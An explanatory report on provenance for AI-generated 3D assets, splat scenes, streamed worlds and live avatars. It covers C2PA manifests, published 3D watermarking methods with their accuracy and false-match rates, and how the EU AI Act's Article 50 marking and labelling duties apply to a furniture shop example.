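A seller on a 3D marketplace can generate a dragon with AI, sign a manifest that describes it as hand-sculpted, and offer it at a higher price. The signature will still be valid. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes this point about pictures, where a manifest that claims human authorship can be valid on the output of an AI model. An attacker can also strip a truthful manifest and attach a new one with different statements.

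The C2PA specification is meant to establish who signed a manifest and that it is well formed, untampered with and connected to the file, but not that its claims are true. The trust list helps more with identifying signers than with judging their honesty. If the company behind a well-known generator signs "a model created this", there is little reason to doubt it, since the company would gain nothing by lying. A seller's claim to have sculpted a 3D dragon by hand is much weaker evidence, because the seller profits if buyers believe it.

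Records can also have gaps and still be valid. If the owner reshapes the chair's back in a program that ignores C2PA and then opens the file in one that supports it, the second program signs the result. In its example of a crop, C2PA's explainer treats the later signer as implicitly vouching for the change. That seems to give too much credit to software that may have no record of what happened to the file earlier.

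*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis, objects that C2PA's hash skips an "exclusion range", where changes go undetected. Some exclusion is unavoidable, because a manifest inside a file can't contain a hash of itself, but the analysis argues that a good system should detect changes to every other bit, including metadata that C2PA didn't write. The C2PA specification acknowledges that earlier versions required further exclusions for video files, which turned out to be insecure. Whoever writes the rules for glTF will have to decide whether to exclude metadata such as the copyright field.

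### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA's main way to recover lost metadata is to keep a copy of the manifest in a repository and link the content to it through what C2PA calls a soft binding. This can be either an invisible watermark that holds an identifier or a fingerprint, a set of numbers that software computes from the content and that stays roughly the same after small edits. Somebody who finds the chair without its manifest could read the watermark or compute the fingerprint and use it to look up the manifest.

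The recovered manifest describes an earlier version of the walnut chair, so its hash won't match the current file. The finder learns where the chair came from but not what has happened to it since.

Identifiers also have to be long enough. If software gives $n$ assets random identifiers of $b$ bits, the chance that at least two of them share one is about

$$P \approx 1 - e^{-n^2/(2\cdot 2^b)}$$

With 64 bits and 5 billion assets, the exponent is about −0.68 and $P$ is about 49%. *Content ARCs* (2025) gives the same figure and describes it as a problem for a system that may need to cover trillions of assets. With 128 bits, $P$ is negligible, but a longer message is harder to hide in a watermark, and even a short one may not survive in a mesh or splat file.

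Fingerprints have a different weakness in 3D because many independently made objects look alike. The silhouette comparison that Pu and colleagues used to look for copied chairs could serve as a fingerprint, but two plain armchairs from unrelated makers might have nearly the same silhouettes. *Authenticated Contradictions* also warns about deliberate collisions, in which an attacker crafts content that will be matched to somebody else's legitimate record.

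A watermark and a manifest are most useful when checked against each other. If the dragon's manifest lists a human sculptor but its watermark comes from a 3D generator, the marketplace has a concrete reason to question the seller. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends using disagreements this way instead of reducing the whole record to a badge.

### What the record gives away

A more complete provenance record can reveal more about the people in it. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) draw attention to location and creator details in these records. The chair's manifest can include the photograph's manifest, so every customer might be able to see where the owner took the picture and with what camera. Manifests can also contain thumbnails. If the owner photographed the chair at home and the generator removed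 the background, a thumbnail in the photograph's ingredient record could still show the living room.

Freelance artists have more to lose than a shop if signed metadata identifies them. Someone who sculpts adult characters under one name and children's toys under another would not want a single record to connect the two names.

C2PA's core standard doesn't require a person's identity, and the signing key normally belongs to the software or device. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* defines an optional extension for people who want to add their name. Editing software can also redact an assertion, but the new claim must record that something was removed. C2PA's explainer gives the hypothetical example of a human rights group doing this to protect someone who filmed police violence.

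An artist could also sign under one pseudonym for years. Buyers could then see that the same sculptor made forty dragons without learning the sculptor's name. But anyone can see that all forty were signed with the same key, so if one is ever linked to the artist's real name, the others are too. An artist can avoid this by signing each dragon with a new key, though buyers then can't tell that the dragons share a maker, and the signatures don't build the artist's reputation.

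## Can an invisible watermark survive in a 3D asset or a streamed world?

A customer's screenshot of the furniture shop's chair doesn't include the manifest, but it might still contain an invisible watermark, because that signal is in the colours of the picture. Marking a photograph is fairly simple because the detector later examines the same photograph, perhaps shrunk or compressed. But a 3D chair has no fixed set of pixels, since the browser computes new ones whenever the chair turns.

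A watermark for a 3D asset therefore has to be detectable in a picture taken from any angle. Ideally, a detector could also read it from the file without rendering anything, and from a single part, such as a cushion, that someone cuts out and puts in another scene. Not everyone needs all of this, because a marketplace has the file, while a journalist usually has only a screenshot.

If the shop watermarked its thirty showroom photographs before software fitted splats to them, the finished showroom would carry almost none of the watermark. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *MarkSplatter* with two image watermarks, HiDDeN and WAM, each carrying a message of 32 bits (ones and zeros). Bit accuracy, the share of bits that the detector read correctly from pictures of the finished splats, was 66% for HiDDeN and 52% for WAM. Guessing would give 50%. The hidden signal differs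 from one photograph to the next, and the software fits a single set of blobs to all of them, so it probably averages most of the signal away.

### Where a splat can hide a signal

Researchers have therefore developed watermarks for the splats themselves. *Intellectual Property Protection for 3D Gaussian Splatting Assets* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveys 24 methods of protecting splat files. The usual aim is to enforce copyright, so an owner who suspects theft checks one asset against one known message. Marking AI-generated content is harder in one respect, because strangers would check enormous numbers of assets, many of which never had a mark.

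Most methods hide the signal in small changes to the numbers that describe each blob. Changing only the colour numbers is popular because it leaves the shape intact, but Zhao and colleagues cite work showing that statistical tests can detect such changes. Spreading the signal over position, size and opacity as well makes it less dependent on any one property. But even a tiny shift in position can visibly damage the picture, and changes to a blob's size or direction tend to show at the edges of objects.

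Some methods store the message in extra numbers attached to each blob. The renderer ignores these numbers, so they don't change the picture, but a program that keeps only the standard numbers will delete the message without anyone seeing a difference.

Choosing between fine and coarse detail involves a similar compromise. Compression often removes changes to fine detail, while changes to broad patches of colour last longer.

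None of this transfers directly to other kinds of 3D file. Qin, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *NGS-Marker* that mesh watermarks move vertices or change how the triangles connect, while point-cloud watermarks shift points or change how densely they are packed. A shop that offers a chair as both a mesh and a splat file would need two watermarks.

### Tuning one asset until its pictures carry a message

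One design adjusts a finished asset in a loop much like the one that fits splats to photographs. It needs a decoder, a neural network that takes a picture and outputs, for each bit of the message, the probability that the bit is 1. For the chair, the software repeats these steps:

1. It renders the marked chair from a randomly chosen angle.
2. It runs the decoder on the picture and compares the result with the intended message.
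3. It compares the picture with one of the unmarked chair from the same angle.
4. It adjusts the blobs to reduce both errors.

The quantity it reduces has this general form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, x_w) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\big[m_i \log p_i + (1-m_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the picture of the original chair and $x_w$ is the picture of the marked one. The intended value of bit $i$ is $m_i$, the decoder's probability that it is 1 is $p_i$, and the number of bits is $n$. If a bit should be 1 and the decoder gives 0.6, that bit contributes 0.51. Once the blobs have changed enough for the decoder to give 0.9, the bit contributes 0.11. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much damage to the picture is acceptable for a clearer message.

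Because the camera moves every round, pictures of the chair from all sides contain the message. But the software has to repeat the whole process for every asset, and again if the owner wants a different message.

Huang and colleagues timed two methods of this kind with 32-bit messages. WateRF, originally designed for NeRFs, took 168 seconds per object and reached a bit accuracy of 90.8%. GaussianMarker took 117 seconds and reached 91.6%. It puts its signal mainly in blobs that contribute little to the picture, such as those near an object's edges. Huang and colleagues developed a competing method, MarkSplatter, so their comparison deserves some suspicion, but two of them, Huang and Wan, had also worked on GaussianMarker and presumably knew how to run it properly.

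### Marking in a single pass

MarkSplatter replaces the loop with a network trained in advance to embed any message. The network runs once per asset, just as image watermarking software runs once per image.

A neural network designed for pictures can't easily process a splat file, because the blobs are in no particular order. MarkSplatter therefore uses a format that arranges the blobs in a grid, like the pixels of an image. Each position holds one blob, with three colour numbers instead of the usual 48. Some 3D generators already produce such grids. For an ordinary splat file, MarkSplatter renders the object from several sides and uses another network to rebuild it as a grid.

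The embedding network changes only the colours. It maps where changes would be most visible and weakens the watermark there. To read the message, a detector predicts, for every pixel of a rendered picture, whether that pixel belongs to a marked object and what the message bits are. These per-pixel predictions help when the object takes up only a small part of a screenshot.

Huang and colleagues trained the system on about 45,000 objects from Objaverse and tested it on 250 others. It read 94.4% of the bits correctly with 32-bit watermarks and 93.4% with 48-bit ones. Embedding took about two and a half seconds per object. At that rate, one machine would need about 290 days to mark ten million assets, compared with 37 years using GaussianMarker.

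They then damaged the results in various ways. The table shows bit accuracy with 32-bit messages:

| Change | WateRF | GaussianMarker | MarkSplatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| Random noise | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| Blur | 90% | 88% | 92% |
| Rotation by up to 30 degrees | 85% | 81% | 92% |
| Shift by up to 20% | 89% | 88% | 92% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 76% | 72% | 89% |
| Resizing | 58% | 62% | 90% |
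| Cropping by up to half | 58% | 59% | 87% |

The older methods nearly fail after resizing and cropping, which happen to pictures online all the time. MarkSplatter does much better, but it was trained on examples with these same kinds of damage, so its scores are weaker evidence of how it would handle damage that nobody anticipated.

Rebuilding an ordinary splat file to add the mark also simplifies the object. In the main tests, the rebuilt object had 65,536 blobs, while the lighter version of a Marble world has 500,000. Each rebuilt blob also has one fixed colour, so the shine on the polished armrest of the shop's chair would no longer change as the viewer moves. Using six views instead of four raised picture quality from 35.1 to 36.2 decibels, which suggests that some of the loss comes from the rebuilding and not from the watermark. MarkSplatter therefore suits single objects from generators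 that already use the grid format much better than it suits a whole showroom.

### Marking the blobs themselves

Someone could copy only the seat cushion from the shop's splat file and place it on a sofa in another scene. Qin and colleagues simulated this kind of copying with three watermarks designed to be read from pictures, including GaussianMarker. They moved part of a marked scene into an unmarked one, rendered the combined scene and tried to read the message. All three watermarks scored between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing, and shortening the message to eight bits didn't help. The detectors were trained on pictures of whole marked scenes, and pictures of partly marked scenes were too different for them to read.

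NGS-Marker reads the message directly from the blobs. Its detector takes a patch of 8,192 neighbouring blobs, and every patch in the scene should give the same message. Qin and colleagues first trained the detector together with a network that embeds messages in single patches. But marking a whole scene patch by patch left visible seams, and repeatedly marking overlapping patches degraded the picture, so they discarded the embedding network. Instead, the software uses the tuning loop again, with a detector for blobs in place of a decoder for pictures. It picks random patches, runs the detector on each and adjusts the blobs until the right message appears everywhere, while keeping the rendered pictures close to the originals.

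In the test with transplanted pieces, NGS-Marker read 99.1% of the bits correctly with 8-bit messages, 97.9% with 16 bits and 94.7% with 24 bits. With 16 bits, marking typically changed the pictures by 1% of the brightness range.

It also withstood changes to the file. Bit accuracy stayed at or above 97% when Qin and colleagues added noise, rotated the scene, deleted up to half the blobs or added up to 50% more. Applying all the changes together lowered it to 96.3%. Moving or resizing the whole scene makes no difference, because the software rescales each patch to a standard size before reading it. As with MarkSplatter, the system had already been exposed to most of these changes before the test, in this case while it was embedding the message. The test also used only four scenes.

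Its weakness is that marking is slow. It took 4 minutes for a figure with about 43,000 blobs, 9 minutes for a chair with 117,000 and 35 minutes for a garden with 589,000. If the time keeps growing in proportion, a full Marble world of two million blobs would take about two hours. The detector is also less reliable on patches of fewer than 2,048 blobs, so it might not identify a cushion made of a few hundred.

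A journalist with only a screenshot can't read a message stored in the blobs, so Qin and colleagues tried putting both kinds of watermark into the same scene. When they added GuardSplat, a method designed for reading from pictures, bit accuracy was 99.1% in pictures and 97.4% in the file, and the scene's quality hardly suffered. This seems the most promising result for splats so far. The picture watermark would presumably fail on a transplanted cushion, as it did on its own, but the one in the blobs could still be read by someone who has the file.

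| Method | Message | Bit accuracy | Picture quality (PSNR) | Time to embed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WateRF | 32 bits | 90.8%, from pictures | 32.6 | 168 seconds |
| GaussianMarker | 32 bits | 91.6%, from pictures | 33.2 | 117 seconds |
| MarkSplatter | 32 bits | 94.4%, from pictures | 35.1 | 2.5 seconds |
| MarkSplatter | 48 bits | 93.4%, from pictures | 34.0 | 2.7 seconds |
| NGS-Marker | 16 bits | 97.9%, from transplanted pieces of the file | 40.2 | 4 to 35 minutes |

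The NGS-Marker row comes from different scenes and a harder test with a shorter message, so its figures don't rank it against the others.

Neither paper's main tests include converting splats into a mesh, which would destroy an NGS-Marker message along with the blobs. A signal in the colours might partly survive if the conversion software paints the mesh from rendered pictures, but this would need testing.

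### Marking inside the generator

A company that runs a 3D generator could build the watermark into the model, so that every asset comes out marked. *GaussianSeal* (2025) takes this approach with a model that generates splats. Extra modules feed the message into the generator's network, a technique called adaptive bit modulation, and a decoder recovers the message from the result. The experiments include tests of how many bits the output can hold, how well the message can be read from new camera angles and the effect of compressing the splats.

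This method has no separate marking step that a company could forget or a user could skip, and it avoids rebuilding the asset afterwards. But the company has to repeat the work for each new generator, and generators change every few months.

Google made the opposite choice for pictures. A separate network adds the SynthID watermark after the generator has finished. SynthID's developers at Google DeepMind, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), explain in *SynthID-Image* that this lets one watermark work with any model. They also point out that some schemes that work during generation make a model's output less varied, which a watermark added afterwards can't do. The drawback is that the network has to add the watermark to a finished picture without spoiling it.

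The argument for building the watermark in from the start is somewhat stronger for 3D assets than for pictures, because adding one afterwards to an ordinary splat file currently requires either minutes of tuning or a simplified copy.

### How often would an unmarked chair pass?

A detector always outputs a string of bits, even for a chair that nobody marked. A few of the bits from a marked chair will come out wrong, so a marketplace can't require a perfect match. It has to choose how many bits must agree with the expected message, and if it sets that number too low, some unmarked chairs will pass by chance.

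If the bits read from an unmarked chair behave like coin tosses, the chance that at least $t$ of $n$ bits match is

$$P = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=t}^{n}\binom{n}{k}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ bits match. Take a 32-bit message and a threshold of 28. There is 1 way for all 32 bits to match, 32 ways for 31, 496 for 30, 4,960 for 29 and 35,960 for 28. That makes 41,449 passing strings out of about 4.29 billion, or one in about 104,000. Among ten million unmarked assets, about 97 would pass.

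With 48 bits and a threshold of 42, the chance of a false match is about one in 20 million, and the expected number among ten million assets falls to 0.5. The threshold is 87.5% of the bits in both cases, but the longer message is safer because chance alone is less likely to produce such a high share of matches over more bits. Similarly, 80% heads is much less likely in 100 coin tosses than in ten.

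The longer message causes few extra missed marks. If errors fall at random, MarkSplatter's accuracy on undamaged pictures means about 97% of marked assets would pass the 32-bit threshold and about 96% would pass the 48-bit one. Heavy cropping lowers its 32-bit accuracy from 94% to 87%, and only about 60% of marked assets would then pass.

Someone who has the file can read the watermark more accurately than someone with one screenshot, by rendering the chair from many angles and taking a majority vote on each bit. If each picture gives 87% accuracy and the errors are independent, five pictures give 98%. The errors probably aren't fully independent, since a bit that is hard to read from one angle may be hard to read from all of them.

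The calculation above assumes that every marked asset carries the same message, such as "made by this generator". If each asset has its own identifier, a match is less informative. A marketplace that compares one unmarked chair with ten million registered 32-bit identifiers, using the same threshold, should expect about 97 matches. Random 32-bit identifiers would also soon repeat. By the formula for shared identifiers, there is an even chance that two assets share one after about 77,000 assets, or about 20 million with 48 bits. The messages in published 3D watermarks are long enough to name a generator, but too short to look up individual manifests in a large public repository.

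NGS-Marker's threshold is looser. Qin and colleagues count a patch as protected when its bits are 75% similar to the owner's identifier. With 16 bits, an unmarked patch would match 12 or more by chance about once in 26 tries, or once in 94 if the rule requires 13. They also found slightly more misclassified blobs with 8-bit messages than with longer ones, which they suspect is due to chance matches. A single matching patch is therefore weak evidence, and an accusation of theft would need many matching patches side by side.

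The coin-toss assumption is the weakest part of these calculations. A detector may lean towards 1 for some bits, or give similar bit strings for all wooden chairs. In either case, the actual false-positive rate could be far higher than calculated. The only way to find out is to run the detector on a very large number of unmarked assets.

All of these figures describe accidents and not deliberate attacks. Researchers have already removed published 3D marks from splat assets.

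### Streamed worlds

Each frame of a streamed world is an ordinary picture, so SynthID can mark Genie's output frame by frame even though there is no file to mark. Google DeepMind (2024) extended the watermark to generated video in May 2024 and said it covers every frame, so even a short clip from the middle of a session should contain it.

The watermark has to fit into the roughly 42 milliseconds Genie has for each frame. Gowal and colleagues aim for a watermark that adds less than 10% to generation time, which for Genie would mean less than about 4 milliseconds a frame. A company could also run the watermark on a separate chip while the generator starts on the next frame. This would keep the frame rate the same but slightly delay the response to each key press. The company can't save time by processing a hundred frames together, as it could with a finished film, because the player is waiting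 for each one.

Gangwar reported that SynthID marks everything Genie 4 generates, but Google was less clear about Genie 3. When Rivas and colleagues announced Project Genie in January, they said users could download videos of their explorations but didn't mention a watermark. Google DeepMind didn't mention one on its Genie 3 page in March either. Genie 3's frames may still have carried SynthID, because Gowal and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that SynthID was "currently watermarking all of Google's AI-generated imagery". Starling Lab's check for metadata wouldn't have detected an invisible watermark.

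Google opened Genie 4 to outside developers on 19 November (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026), so a player may meet a Genie world inside a game with no Google branding. The word "everything" in Gangwar's report suggests that Google adds the watermark on its servers before sending the frames, in which case every frame the developer receives will carry it. But the game might then shrink the frames, change their colours or draw a menu over them, which could damage the watermark.

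A player who records the screen then puts the frames through several changes. The stream is already compressed, the recording software compresses it again and may also change the size or frame rate, and a social media app compresses it a third time. Someone who films the monitor with a phone adds a slanted angle and glare. Gowal and colleagues designed SynthID to withstand everyday changes such as compression and simple geometric transformations, and an external version called SynthID-O beat the other methods they tested across a wide range of such changes. This is encouraging, but they tested it on images. Gangwar doesn't give a detection rate for recorded Genie sessions, which is the figure a newsroom would need.

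Having many frames helps a detector if it combines them sensibly. In their comparison, Gowal and colleagues set every method to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one unmarked picture in a thousand. A one-minute clip at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames. If a detector with that setting flagged a clip whenever any single frame looked marked, it would wrongly flag about 76% of unmarked one-minute clips, assuming that errors in different frames were independent. A sensible detector would require a large share of the frames to look marked. Neighbouring frames look alike, so their errors aren't independent, and 1,440 frames provide far less evidence than 1,440 independent tests would, though still much more than one frame.

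### Live avatars

The talking avatar on the shop's website is generated on a server and sent out as video, so its provider can mark the frames in the same way. Speed is less of a problem here, because a fast system such as *LeapTalk* can generate a frame in about 5 milliseconds, and at 25 frames a second one is due every 40 milliseconds. The provider can mark the voice too, which is useful because a recording that loses the picture may keep the sound. Google's SynthID has an audio version.

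Video calls compress faces heavily and lower the resolution when the connection is poor. A watermark that works on a website's video may therefore not survive a bad call, and an impostor could use a poor connection to avoid detection.

Avatars that run on a phone or headset may never pass through a provider's server, so the app on the device would have to add the watermark. A fraudster who controls the device can use one that doesn't. A video-call service can mark only the avatars it generates itself, because any others reach it as ordinary video, with no record of whether they came from a camera or an avatar program.

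A watermark in the avatar's splats might help with this. If the stored head carries a message that can be read from any angle, every frame rendered from it will carry the message too, with no extra work per frame. The watermark would also stay with the avatar if a thief copied the file and ran it elsewhere, a kind of misuse that avatar fingerprinting tries to detect by studying facial movement. Huang and colleagues and Qin and colleagues used objects and scenes that hold still, so their experiments don't settle whether this would work. An avatar's splats move as its expression changes, which would disturb the signal. The experiment is worth running, and the avatar makers have the data for it.

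### Who can read the marks

Reading a 3D asset's watermark requires the right detector, so the watermark is of little use to the public if only its owner has one. GaussianMarker's method of reading the watermark from the file needs a separate detector for every scene, which is workable for an artist with one valuable model but impractical for a marketplace. MarkSplatter and NGS-Marker each use one detector for all assets, so a marketplace could run either of them on every upload. However, a detector for one type of watermark can't detect the others, so the marketplace would need to know which to look for.

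Google has opened SynthID's detector in stages. In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues described it as available to "trusted testers". A month later, Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, announced that anyone could ask the Gemini app whether Google's AI had generated or edited an image. Google's tools also accept video and audio. This helps a reader who finds a suspicious clip of a Fort Worth street in the 1920s, if they think to check it and have the file, but it doesn't help someone in the middle of a video call.

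A negative answer means only that the detector found no Google watermark. The clip could come from another company's model or from a camera, or it could have had a watermark that degraded. A positive answer doesn't prove that Google's AI generated the whole picture, because it also covers pictures the AI only edited.

Companies have a reason to keep detectors closed, because anyone who can query one without limit can keep altering a picture and checking whether the mark is still there. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries and giving the embedding software only to trusted customers, and say that perfect security is impossible. They also worry about forgery. If a fraudster could add SynthID to genuine footage of a crime, the detector would help the criminal dismiss the footage as AI-generated. The embedding software therefore needs at least as much protection as the detector.

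Gowal and colleagues also expect platforms to run detectors on most of what people share, so viewers would not need to check for themselves. Detectors would run far more often than embedders, which makes their speed more important. Checking 3D files would be more work, because a platform can scan a picture once but has to render a splat file before it can look for a picture-based mark.

### What open-weight models change

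All of this depends on someone wanting to add the mark. When a company keeps its generator on its own servers, as Google does with Genie, users can't access the step that adds the watermark. When a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, people can run it on their own computers and change the software around it, so they can skip a watermark that is added as a separate step after generation. Microsoft's TRELLIS and Tencent's Hunyuan3D are open in this way, and Starling Lab notes that Tencent's world generator HunyuanWorld is too.

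Building the mark into the weights, as GaussianSeal does, makes it harder to leave out through accident or indifference, and most users of an open model have no reason to try. But anyone who has the weights can retrain them, so a determined user doesn't have to keep the mark. Detection is also difficult to arrange, because attackers can practise against a published detector, while keeping it private means the public has to rely on the developer to run it for a model the developer no longer controls.

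A marketplace could mark every asset itself at upload, which would take two and a half seconds per asset with MarkSplatter. The mark would help trace copies by showing that an asset had passed through that marketplace. It wouldn't show whether a model or a person had made the dragon, since the marketplace would have only the seller's word for that.

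## What does the law require to be marked or labelled?

Several governments now require companies to watermark AI-generated content. The EU's rules for virtual worlds, in Article 50 of its AI Act, are especially detailed and have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50 gives different duties to providers, who supply an AI system under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally.

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
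|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI interaction | provider | building the system so that people know they are dealing with AI |
| Marking | provider | putting machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video, and giving people a way to detect them |
| Deepfake labelling | deployer | telling viewers or listeners that AI made or altered the content |

Deployers must also tell people about systems that infer emotions or sort people by physical traits. For example, a game that infers the player's emotions from a camera needs a notice before it starts.

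The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the authorities that enforce Article 50 will probably follow them.

### Who has to comply, and since when

The furniture shop is a deployer, and the company that supplied its avatar is a provider. If the owner had commissioned a custom avatar system and run it under the shop's name, the shop would be a provider too. A platform that only carries other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer, so Facebook's role in showing the fake Mark Carney advertisements would fall under other laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act.

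The EU's rules can also apply to companies outside the EU. A provider in California has to comply if it offers its system in the EU. A shop in Britain has to label its deepfakes if it expects people in the EU to see them, which includes any it posts on the open internet.

Anyone who releases an open-source AI system has the same duties as a commercial provider, but someone who releases only a component for others to build on has none of these duties. Whether Microsoft's TRELLIS counts as a component or a system could depend on how much working software comes with the weights.

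People who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons don't have to label them, even if they post them on social media. For example, someone who records a walk through the Fort Worth Stockyards in Project Genie's black-and-white style and posts it as a joke doesn't have to add a label, although Google still has to mark what its system generates. An activity that brings in regular income counts as professional, so a fraudster who lives off fake investments is legally required to label the fake Carney, though this requirement is unlikely to help anyone.

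An amendment gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026), this was the only part of Article 50 that was delayed. Marble dates from 2025, so it qualified for the extra four months. Genie 4 and Atlas came out in autumn 2026, so they had to comply from their first day on the EU market. Deepfakes from before 2 August need no label.

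### Virtual reality counts as video, but a mesh needs no mark

The marking duty covers text, images, audio and video, but does not list virtual worlds. The Commission includes them by defining video as a sequence of images over time. Virtual and augmented reality fit this definition, with or without sound. The duty also covers generated 3D images, 3D video and 3D audio.

The Commission says that digital artefacts used to produce 3D content, such as point clouds and meshes, need no mark. It doesn't mention Gaussian splats, but they serve the same purpose, so they probably need no mark either. Textures are harder to classify. A generated picture of walnut grain is plainly an image when the owner saves it as a PNG, but inside the chair's .glb file it is arguably just part of the 3D model.

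The Commission doesn't explain the exemption where it states it. One likely reason is that Article 50 is meant to help people recognise AI-generated content, and people don't usually look at a list of vertices. There is also no agreed way to mark a mesh.

But the exemption leaves a gap once ordinary software renders the mesh:

1. A model generates the shop's chair as a mesh, and its provider doesn't have to mark the file.
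2. The shop puts the mesh on its website. The shop is a deployer, so the marking duty doesn't apply to it.
3. The customer's browser computes pictures of the chair. The Commission gives "a rendered frame" as an example of simple data processing that falls outside the marking duty.
4. The customer takes a screenshot. It shows an object that AI partly invented, it carries no mark, and nobody has broken the rule.

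This is an inference from several paragraphs of the Commission's guidelines, which don't state it directly. One argument against it is that the Commission also says providers must mark the "final form" of each generated asset, and the final form of a chair could be the picture the customer sees. But the provider doesn't control that picture, and could mark it only by hiding a signal in the mesh, which the Commission says it doesn't have to do.

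But if the owner exports a video of the showroom from Marble, World Labs has to mark it. The same room can therefore be marked or unmarked, depending on the export format the owner picks. The Commission could narrow this gap by revising its guidelines, but Article 50 requires only what is technically feasible. 3D watermarks are still research projects, and the Commission says providers needn't adopt experimental techniques.

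### Digital twins, game production and live worlds

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a person, an object or a system. If AI generates it as text, images, audio or video, it needs a mark. Strictly technical output is exempt if only a limited group of professionals can see it and there are safeguards against leaks. A factory's AI-generated simulation of a machine that cuts chair legs would qualify as long as only the factory's engineers use it, but not if the factory planned to send customers a video of it.

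Film, game and advertising studios generate a lot of material that they never release. The Commission exempts this material from marking unless it is the system's final output. A generated film sequence that players watch in the finished game therefore needs a mark. A generated tree that an artist places in a hand-built forest usually reaches the player as a mesh, so it would be exempt anyway. A company that sells a generator to the public can't tell which pictures studios will keep internal, so it will probably mark all of them.

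A streamed world may qualify for another exception, which covers content that a system generates in real time and the user consumes immediately, without anyone recording, storing or sharing it. Marking must also be technically infeasible, and users must know that the content is AI-generated, for example from a notice at the start of the session.

Google would struggle to use this exception for Genie 4 because it reportedly watermarks everything the model generates, which suggests that marking is feasible. Project Genie has let users download videos of their sessions. The Commission says feasibility doesn't depend on one provider's resources, so Google's watermarking could also weaken smaller rivals' claims to the exception. Those rivals could reply that they don't have to use a technique that nobody sells.

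The condition about recording is awkward, because any player can record their screen. The Commission doesn't say whether a player's own recording, which the provider never sees, makes the exception no longer apply.

### When people must know that a character is AI

A provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The Commission interprets "obvious" strictly, to mean that there is almost no room for doubt.

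AI characters in a single-player game can meet this test, because the player knows that no other person can be controlling them. But it must also be obvious to vulnerable players, such as young children, that the characters are AI. Realistic human avatars in virtual reality fail the test, because users may be unable to tell whether a person is controlling them. For example, a lifelike assistant in a shop's virtual showroom could be an employee.

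Whether a human could plausibly be behind the character matters more than whether the setting is fictional. This makes multiplayer games harder to judge. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, the draft guidelines listed video games in general as a setting where it may be obvious that a character is AI, whereas the final version refers to single-player games. In an online village full of other players, someone could mistake an AI blacksmith for a human player. A permanent "AI" tag above the blacksmith's head would prevent this.

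The shop's avatar looks and sounds like the owner and talks to the general public, so it can't rely on the exception. Its provider must include a clear notice at the start of the conversation. Calling the avatar an "assistant", adding a line to the terms of use or embedding an invisible watermark is not enough. The avatar must also identify itself as AI if a customer asks. The Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions and services for children.

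### When a chair, a room or a face is a deepfake

Under the AI Act, AI-made or AI-altered pictures, sound and video are deepfakes if they closely resemble something "existing" and people could mistake them for the real thing. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so the invented couple who recommend the armchair count as a deepfake. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't count, because nobody would believe it.

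The draft guidelines already included subjects that "can exist or could have existed in reality". The inclusion of plausible subjects in the final guidelines was therefore a smaller change than the European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) suggests by describing it as an expansion.

Whether content falsely appears authentic depends on the context, including what the audience expects. The deployer's intentions don't matter. The Commission uses a more protective standard here than for AI characters, because the deployer must consider everyone likely to see the content, including children and older people, not just an average person.

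A generated picture of a product is a deepfake if it could mislead people about the product's appearance, quality or use. If a shop's picture shows a chair with a smooth oak back and the real one is bare plywood, the shop needs a label even if the owner meant no harm. If the two backs match, the shop could argue that it doesn't need one, but the owner has to compare the picture with the real chair to know whether they do. The shop might also argue that a rendered picture isn't AI-generated. That argument is weak because the Commission's remark about rendered frames concerns marking, not labelling, and the customer is misled either way.

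A real product in front of a generated background isn't a deepfake, provided that the picture doesn't mislead people about the product. A shop can therefore display its products in a generated showroom without a label. But if the shop presents the showroom as a tour of its actual premises and the model has added a workshop at the back, the tour misrepresents a real place and needs a label.

The Commission gives a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff as an example of a deepfake. The shop owner's avatar is very similar, and the owner's consent doesn't remove the duty to label it. A notice such as "You are talking to an AI version of the owner" could serve as both the deepfake label and the provider's notice that people are interacting with AI.

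### The lighter rule for fiction

A deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work still needs a label, but the label must not spoil the work. This lighter rule covers a film with a digital replica of a dead actor and a game with simulations of real people. A generated forest or castle in a game usually needs no label, because the Commission doesn't consider it a deepfake.

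It must be obvious to the audience that the work is fictional. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary labelling rule applies. A generated walk through ancient Rome would need an ordinary label if a museum presented it as history and visitors might mistake invented buildings for documented ones. Advertising can occasionally qualify as creative, but the Commission rules out a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers demonstrate a product. The invented couple on the shop's website would probably need an ordinary label for the same reason.

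The lighter rule applies only to labelling. It doesn't override data protection or copyright law, or allow a game studio to use an actor's face without permission.

Applied to the shop, the rules work out roughly as follows:

| Content | Mark from the provider | Label from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Chair as a mesh | no | yes, if it could mislead customers about the real chair |
| Video of the chair from the generator | yes | yes, on the same condition |
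| Showroom as splats, rendered in a browser | probably not | yes, if customers would take it for the real premises |
| Owner's avatar | yes, in picture and sound | yes, and the provider must build in an AI notice |
| Invented couple in an advertisement | yes | yes |

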